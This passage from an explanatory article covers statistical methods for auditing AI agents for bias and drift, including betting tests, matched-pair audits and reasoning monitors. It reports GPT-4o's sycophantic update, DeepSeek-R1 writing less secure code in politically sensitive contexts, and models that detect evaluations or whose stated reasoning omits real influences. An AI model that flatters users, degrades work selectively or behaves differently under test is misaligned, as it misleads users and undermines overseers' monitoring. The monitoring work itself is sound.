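If A's share is 52% from the start, the sceptic reaches £20 after about 3,700 orders. The arithmetic is nearly the same as CUSUM's, which adds 0.039, the logarithm of 1.04, for each order to A. Unlike in CUSUM, nothing resets her losses. If she had first placed the same bets through 10,000 unbiased orders, she would typically have well under a penny left when the bias began.

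A real auditor doesn't know how large the bias is, or which way it runs. Chugg and colleagues compare a model's decisions about two groups, such as applicants from two ethnic groups. At each step the auditor receives one decision for each group, Y⁰ and Y¹, and multiplies the sceptic's money by

1 + λ(Y⁰ − Y¹)

The stake λ starts at zero. An algorithm adjusts it after each result, so the sceptic bets more on whichever group the evidence favours, but never more than half her money. The expected number of steps grows roughly as 1/Δ² times a logarithmic factor, where Δ is the gap between the groups. The test still detects a gap that opens partway through the audit if it stays above some minimum, but may miss one that closes again.

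Researchers compared the betting test with a conventional test repeated on each new batch of decisions, using credit, census and health insurance data. Without a correction for repeated testing, the conventional test produced far more false alarms than it should have. Halving the permitted false alarm risk with each batch usually brought false alarms under control but made the test slow. The betting test stayed within its false alarm limit and was almost always the fastest for a given rate of false alarms.

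### Tolerating a small bias

With enough data, a test will detect a bias too small to matter, or an error in the reference. If an unbiased buyer would have given A 50.5% of the orders, a test against exactly 50% will eventually flag every unbiased agent as biased.

Chugg and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, ε, and the detection delay depends on how far the bias exceeds it. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a share of 52% exceeds it by only one point, so detecting the bias takes roughly four times as many orders as with no tolerance.

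*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) measured how many queries an audit needs to detect bias in models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The auditor tolerated a gap of 5 percentage points between men and women in how often the model predicted a high income. When the real gap was 17.2 points, the audit took about 190 queries on average. When it was 9.2 points, the audit took about 2,350, and a quarter of the runs reached no verdict within the limit of 4,000.

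A second measure covered only people who actually earned that much. Two models had gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, and 80% and 70% of their audits, respectively, ended without a verdict. Wrong verdicts were rare, although Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim an exact guarantee for their stopping rule. A regulator who sets a tolerance of 5 points would probably get many inconclusive audits of systems with gaps just above that.

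When the auditor could see the raw score behind each prediction, the audit that had taken 2,350 queries took about 710. The purchasing agent's owner might similarly need fewer orders to detect a bias if they recorded how strongly the model favoured A on each one, since a series of narrow preferences for A reveals more than the choices alone. But the raw scores brought no consistent benefit on the second measure, and they show a bias in the scores, which isn't quite the same as a bias in the decisions.

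### Monitors that learn what to count

A recent method, the e-detector, combines the betting approach with CUSUM. It starts a new £1 bet at every output, so one bet always begins just before the change. It raises an alarm when the bets' combined value reaches, for example, £100,000, which guarantees an average of at least 100,000 outputs between false alarms. Using the value of the most successful bet instead of the total gives a version of CUSUM.

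*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends e-detectors to text and images, where people may not know in advance what to count. In one version, a language model uses the outputs so far to generate yes-or-no questions whose answers seem to be changing. The monitor then bets on the answers for the next output. When mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88% in a stream of restaurant reviews, the method quickly learned to use the question of whether a review mentioned the atmosphere.

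They also tried the method on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe in a hospital's rheumatology department, before and after a known model update. The monitors that learned what to measure detected the change much faster than those with a fixed measure. The questions also helped explain the change. After the update, clinicians less often had to restructure the notes or cut redundant text.

An organisation could use such a monitor to find a bias that nobody had thought to count, but a slow drift would be much harder to detect. By the formula for I, each restaurant review carried about 370 times as much information about the change as one of the purchasing agent's orders does at 52%. Like behaviour analytics software, the monitor misses any bias already present in the sample of outputs it learns from. Zhou and colleagues prove their limit on false alarms only for very large samples, though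 samples of 30 worked well in their experiments. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a similarly weakened guarantee in a monitor for single agent runs.

Sometimes an organisation needs a language model to judge an attribute, such as how encouraging a recruitment agent's emails are. An update to the judge can look like drift in the agent. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a test, anchored to human judgements, that remains valid under constant checking and can distinguish a change in the agent from a change in the judge.

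### Choices that aren't independent

The standard error of √n / 2 assumes that the agent chooses a supplier independently for each order. Suppose it instead handles orders in batches of ten and always picks one supplier for the whole batch. Its 1,000 monthly orders then reflect only 100 separate choices, and the true standard error of A's share is 5 percentage points instead of 1.6. An alarm line at 54.7% would go off by chance in about 18% of months. The purchasing agent's deviation after month four would be 1.0 standard errors instead of 3.2.

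An agent that remembers its past orders can cause a milder form of the same problem. Lorden's formula can still hold when outputs are somewhat dependent, but according to *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017), this requires stronger conditions on how quickly the average evidence per output settles. Betting doesn't avoid the problem either, because once the sceptic has seen the first order in a batch, she knows the other nine and can win money from an unbiased agent.

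If the log shows where batches begin and end, the analyst can count each batch as one choice. Otherwise, the analyst can replace the formula with the month-to-month variation in A's share from a period when people handled the orders, although people may not batch orders as the agent does.

### A changing mix of orders

A's share can also rise because the orders have changed. If a new office places 40 urgent orders a month that only A can deliver in time, an unbiased agent will give A 52% of the total, and a CUSUM with a reference of 50% will raise a false alarm after about 14,400 orders. Giving each order its own reference, rᵢ, prevents this if the log includes delivery dates.

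The log may also be unrepresentative. If orders from one region make up 10% of the agent's work but 20% of the log, each order from that region should count half as much. Chugg and colleagues build such weights into their bets and tested them on insurance data collected unevenly across four regions. The test stayed within its false-alarm limit but took longer to detect the bias. The auditor also has to know the true mix, or at least how far off an estimate of it could be.

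### Few decisions and high stakes

Some agents will never produce enough outputs to reveal a small bias. For example, an agent might help choose between two equally good contractors for 12 large building projects a year, and favour one of them 62% of the time. By Lorden's formula, CUSUM would need about 400 contracts to detect this, or 33 years' worth. The betting test with a 5% risk would need about 100, or eight to nine years' worth.

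The favoured contractor would have to win all 12 projects in a single year to pass three standard errors. An agent with a 62% preference would produce that result about once in 300 years. But a single contract may be worth more than all the paper orders the purchasing agent ever handles.

Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't help much. If the organisation investigated whenever one particular contractor won at least nine of the 12 projects, it would investigate an unbiased agent in 7% of years and the biased one in about 27%. It could instead collect hundreds of choices in a week by having the agent choose between contractors for invented projects. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers a test for such exercises that stays valid even if the auditor picks each case based on earlier results and stops at any point. The invented projects would have to resemble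 real ones closely, because an agent that shows no bias on simple test cases may still favour one contractor when it reads a 200-page bid.

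## What the outputs should be compared with

Most of the tests so far compare supplier A's share with 50%, because the example assumes that A and B are equally good. A real organisation has no standard to look up, so it has to work out what unbiased recommendations would have looked like. Rao and colleagues found that people who monitor AI systems lack trusted guidelines on methods and are often unsure what to measure.

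The organisation can rerun a fixed set of test orders, compare orders that differ in only one detail, ask people to judge a sample again, or wait to see how the orders turn out.

### A fixed set of test orders

The purchasing agent's owner could save 200 past orders along with everything the agent saw when it handled them, including prices, delivery dates and product descriptions. Once a month, a program could run the agent on this data, with the email tool disconnected, and count how often it recommends A. Running each order five times gives 1,000 choices.

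The test orders stay the same, so a new office or a late delivery can't affect the result. If A's share of these orders rises by more than chance would explain, the agent has changed. The owner can also test a new version of the model before any buyer sees its recommendations.

The test orders need right answers to reveal a bias that the agent had from the start. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tested shopping agents on listings that were identical except that one was cheaper. When the discount was only 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper listing more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o more than 25%. The purchasing agent doesn't make this kind of mistake, so the test must include orders on which A and B tie to catch its bias. The right answer on those is an even split over many orders.

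The test can also miss the drift if it leaves out the cause. Suppose the agent's preference for A comes from its memory of past orders. If the program starts each test with an empty memory, A's share of the test orders will stay at about 50% all year while its share of real orders rises to 62%. The program should therefore load a copy of the agent's current memory for each test and discard it afterwards so the test doesn't influence real orders.

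A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Rao and colleagues mention cases of models detecting that they were being evaluated. Real orders are probably harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, though a request dated last December could still reveal the test. Test orders also go out of date as suppliers change their products. An owner who replaces them all at once can no longer compare results with earlier months, so it is better to add new orders and keep some of the old ones.

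### Swapping the suppliers' names

A matched pair is two inputs that are identical except for one attribute. If, across many such pairs, the agent treats the two inputs differently more often than chance would explain, that attribute must be affecting its decisions.

Suppose both suppliers offer printer paper for £18 with delivery in two days. The first version of the order keeps the original data. In the second, a program swaps only the suppliers' names, so A's name appears beside B's price, delivery date and description. The table shows what an agent would choose if A's offer came first in the original list and a single preference decided the choice.

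| What the agent prefers | Original order | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The name "A" | A | A |
| A's product description | A | B |
| Whichever offer comes first | A | B |

Real agents choose partly at random, so the owner needs many pairs. Suppose that in month twelve the agent picks the name "A" 62% of the time, whichever offer it appears beside. Out of 500 pairs, the agent would pick A both times in about 192 and B both times in about 72. In the other 236 it would pick each name once, which reveals no preference between the names. McNemar's test compares the first two counts, b and c:

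χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|192 − 72| − 1)² / (192 + 72) ≈ 53.6

An agent that ignored the names would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

The great advantage of the name swap is that nobody has to know A's fair share. If B's deliveries had become slower, an even split would be the wrong reference, but the name swap would still work because each name would appear once with the fast delivery and once with the slow one. An unbiased agent that cared about speed would pick each name once.

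The test detects only a preference for the attribute that changes. If A wins orders because its product description is persuasive, swapping the names will reveal no preference for A's name, and B will keep losing orders. To separate the three preferences in the table, the owner can run four versions of each order, one for each combination of name assignment and list position.

An option's position can strongly affect whether an agent chooses it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* placed eight products at random on a page and estimated how position affected the choice. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 picked 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be picked about five times as often in the second or third column of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. *Can AI Judge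 You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order preferences were comparable to the demographic effects the audit was meant to measure. If an owner always listed A first, an agent that preferred the first offer could easily appear to prefer A.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls matched audits the gold standard for showing that discrimination caused a difference, but warns that they are expensive. An employer may need dozens of matched résumés for each type of job, and must repeat the audit whenever the model changes. Swapping two supplier names takes only a short program, although an agent that can visit A's website might notice that the offer doesn't match it.

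### Pairs of job applicants

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a matched-pair audit of 14 language models. They took 6,006 real US job postings and invented four pairs of applicants for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview.

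| Model | Released | White "yes" rate minus Black "yes" rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points, not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8% of the total. The answers favored the White applicant in 953 of these pairs and the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of all pairs.

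Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured applicants with Black names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models after the initial stage explain the reversal. They didn't test this, and the contrast between generations depends on a single model from 2023.

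An employer can't rely on last year's audit after changing models, because the bias may have disappeared or reversed. An audit that changed only the race suggested by the names would have missed the gender gap in Claude 3 Haiku. The model showed no significant racial gap, but it answered yes for women 5.80 percentage points more often than for men, the largest gender gap in the study.

The models gave one-word answers, and Gao and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 models. A recruitment agent that reads long résumés and searches for more information might behave differently.

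### Code for customers in Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, applied a similar design to programming. CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, and varied the part of the instructions that described the customer, for instance by adding that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model attempted each task five times under each of 121 variants, including one with no such description, for a total of 30,250 answers.

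None of these descriptions was relevant to the task. Without them, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. For the industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, an increase of 43% (CrowdStrike calls this "almost 50%"). Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

Taken alone, the Tibet result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each variant produced 250 answers. If the baseline also came from 250 answers and all the answers were independent, a gap of 8.2 points would be about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce one or two increases that large among 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike reports that several variants had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't describe its test or say how it corrected for the number of comparisons. The pattern across variants is more convincing than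 the Tibet figure, because the affected variants concerned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative traits. The study found a bias in one fixed model, not a change over time.

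### Asking people to judge again

When no formula gives the right answer and no single attribute is under suspicion, the organisation can ask people to make a sample of the decisions again. For the purchasing agent, a program would pick orders at random, remove the suppliers' names, shuffle the two offers and hide the agent's recommendation. Experienced buyers would choose an offer for each order, and an analyst would compare their choices with the agent's.

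If the buyers choose A's offer half the time and the agent chooses it 62% of the time, the expected difference reaches three standard errors after about 310 orders. That is twice as many as with a known reference of 50%, because the buyers' choices also vary by chance. At five minutes an order, 310 orders would take about 26 hours.

Hiding the recommendation matters because a buyer who has read a good case for A may agree with it. Hiding the names prevents loyalty to a supplier from affecting the choice, but it can also hide useful information, such as A's record of damaged deliveries. The program should therefore include those records with each offer. Neither step protects against every bias that the buyers share with the agent. If A's description misleads people as well as the agent, the buyers will choose A too often, and the analyst will conclude that the agent is fair.

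People also can't judge everything an agent does when it works at high speed. CrowdStrike used a language model to score the security of its 30,250 answers, and one person scored 85 randomly chosen answers to check the model. The model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, which suggests that its scores were reasonable overall. However, the person scored fewer than one answer per variant, so the check couldn't show whether the model judged code that mentioned Tibet more harshly. Removing such words before scoring would have reduced the risk of this bias.

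### Waiting for the outcome

The organisation can also check how decisions turned out. It might compare the prices it paid, the quality of the goods or the number of rejected applicants who successfully appealed. Results like these can expose an agent that chooses badly even when its recommendations are persuasive.

The organisation can't detect the bias in the running example from outcomes, because A and B perform equally well. Outcome data is also incomplete, because the organisation sees how A handled an order but not how B would have handled it. Similarly, an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. One remedy is to assign a small share of the orders at random, such as 50 a month, and compare the two suppliers' results on those. This does little harm if the suppliers are about equally good.

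Appeals can also misrepresent how errors are distributed, because some groups appeal more often than others. Suppose a recruitment agent wrongly rejects 100 applicants from each of two groups. If 50 people from one group and ten from the other appeal, and every appeal succeeds, the agent will appear to have wrongly rejected five times as many people from the first group. A group that distrusts the employer may hardly appeal at all.

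Some outcomes, such as those of a building contract, take years to become known. An organisation may therefore use a faster substitute, such as whether users like the agent's answers, but a biased agent can do well on it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. An agreeable answer is often a good one, so the fault was partly a tendency to be too agreeable across many answers.

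The update generally did well on OpenAI's test sets before launch, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the trial users responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was poorly suited to catching the fault. OpenAI included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures in such trials, and the update had also trained the model on those ratings. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings encourages it, and a trial based on the same ratings makes it look like an improvement.

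The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

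This was a step change, which should be easier to detect than gradual drift because OpenAI had an old version and a new one to compare. Matched pairs of prompts could have helped. For example, a tester could ask each question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and count how often the model agreed with both. OpenAI has since said it is adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

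### The Claude faults

Anthropic took much longer to find the cause of a problem that began on 5 August 2025. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models. The first sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. A routine change on 29 August misdirected more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The other two faults appeared on 25 and 26 August, and one of them occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

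Some users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. It deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. On 12 September, Anthropic reported in a public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it saw no ongoing issues, but the fix did not reach the last outside platform until 18 September.

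Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Random variation in scores can also hide a small fault. If someone had run a 1,000-question test through the affected service in early August, about eight questions would have gone to the wrong servers. Failing all eight would have lowered Claude's score by at most 0.8 percentage points, less than the standard error of about 1.3 points for a model that normally passes 80%. A test on correctly configured servers would have missed the fault. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

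Reading a sample of the bad answers would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. An organisation that wants people to reassess its agent's outputs may face the same restriction.

In both this case and the GPT-4o update, the models did what they had permission to do, but did it worse. No attacker was involved, and neither case was a security breach.

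In March 2026, users were again the first to notice problems, this time with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product initially reproduced what users had complained about. Anthropic eventually traced the problems to three changes, including an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. This was a matched comparison, with the same tasks and instructions that differed by one line, but it revealed the drop only after the engineers had widened the test set.

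### Monitoring the stated reasons

All of these methods examine results, which can stay the same while the agent's reasons change. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that consistently approves 73% of credit applications. If it begins approving them for different reasons, the approval rate won't reveal the change, but someone might be able to exploit the new reasons to get bad applications approved.

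They propose monitoring the reasoning that the agent writes out before it acts. A separate model converts each piece of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average vector from a set of approved runs serves as a fixed baseline, g. The monitor compares it with p, the average from the agent's latest runs:

D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

D is zero when the two averages point in the same direction, and grows as they diverge. If D passes a threshold, a person reviews some of the reasoning. If it passes one and a half times the threshold, or the first warning persists for too long, the system takes the agent out of service.

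For the riskiest agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj require a baseline of at least 500 runs that cover the agent's documented tasks, and people must approve the reasoning in at least 10% of them. A new version of the underlying model invalidates the baseline, and the agent stays suspended until it passes validation again. But the reviewers approve runs individually, so an agent that favoured A from the start could pass.

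The method has been tested only in a simulation that used artificial vectors and no language model. The monitor flagged all seven agents whose vectors had shifted and none of the ten others. However, the shifts were large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the result is little evidence of how well the monitor detects slow drift.

This monitor would probably miss the purchasing agent's drift because the change is too small. Suppose the average argument for A and the average argument for B have a similarity of 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A shift from an even split to 62% for A would then give a D of about 0.0015, while the lowest threshold in the simulation was about 0.02. Counting the suppliers is far more sensitive to this shift. The monitor would be more useful if A's share stayed at 50% but the agent stopped mentioning delivery dates and began to cite A's reputation.

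Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that stated reasoning is only a proxy, because a model's explanation can omit what influenced its decision. A large, lasting change in the stated reasons deserves a review, but stable reasons don't prove that the agent is still deciding in the same way. They recommend using the method alongside checks on results.

In CrowdStrike's study, DeepSeek-R1's final responses did not always match its reasoning. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of those cases, its reasoning included a note that the group was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical work and a detailed plan for the code, but the final response was a refusal.
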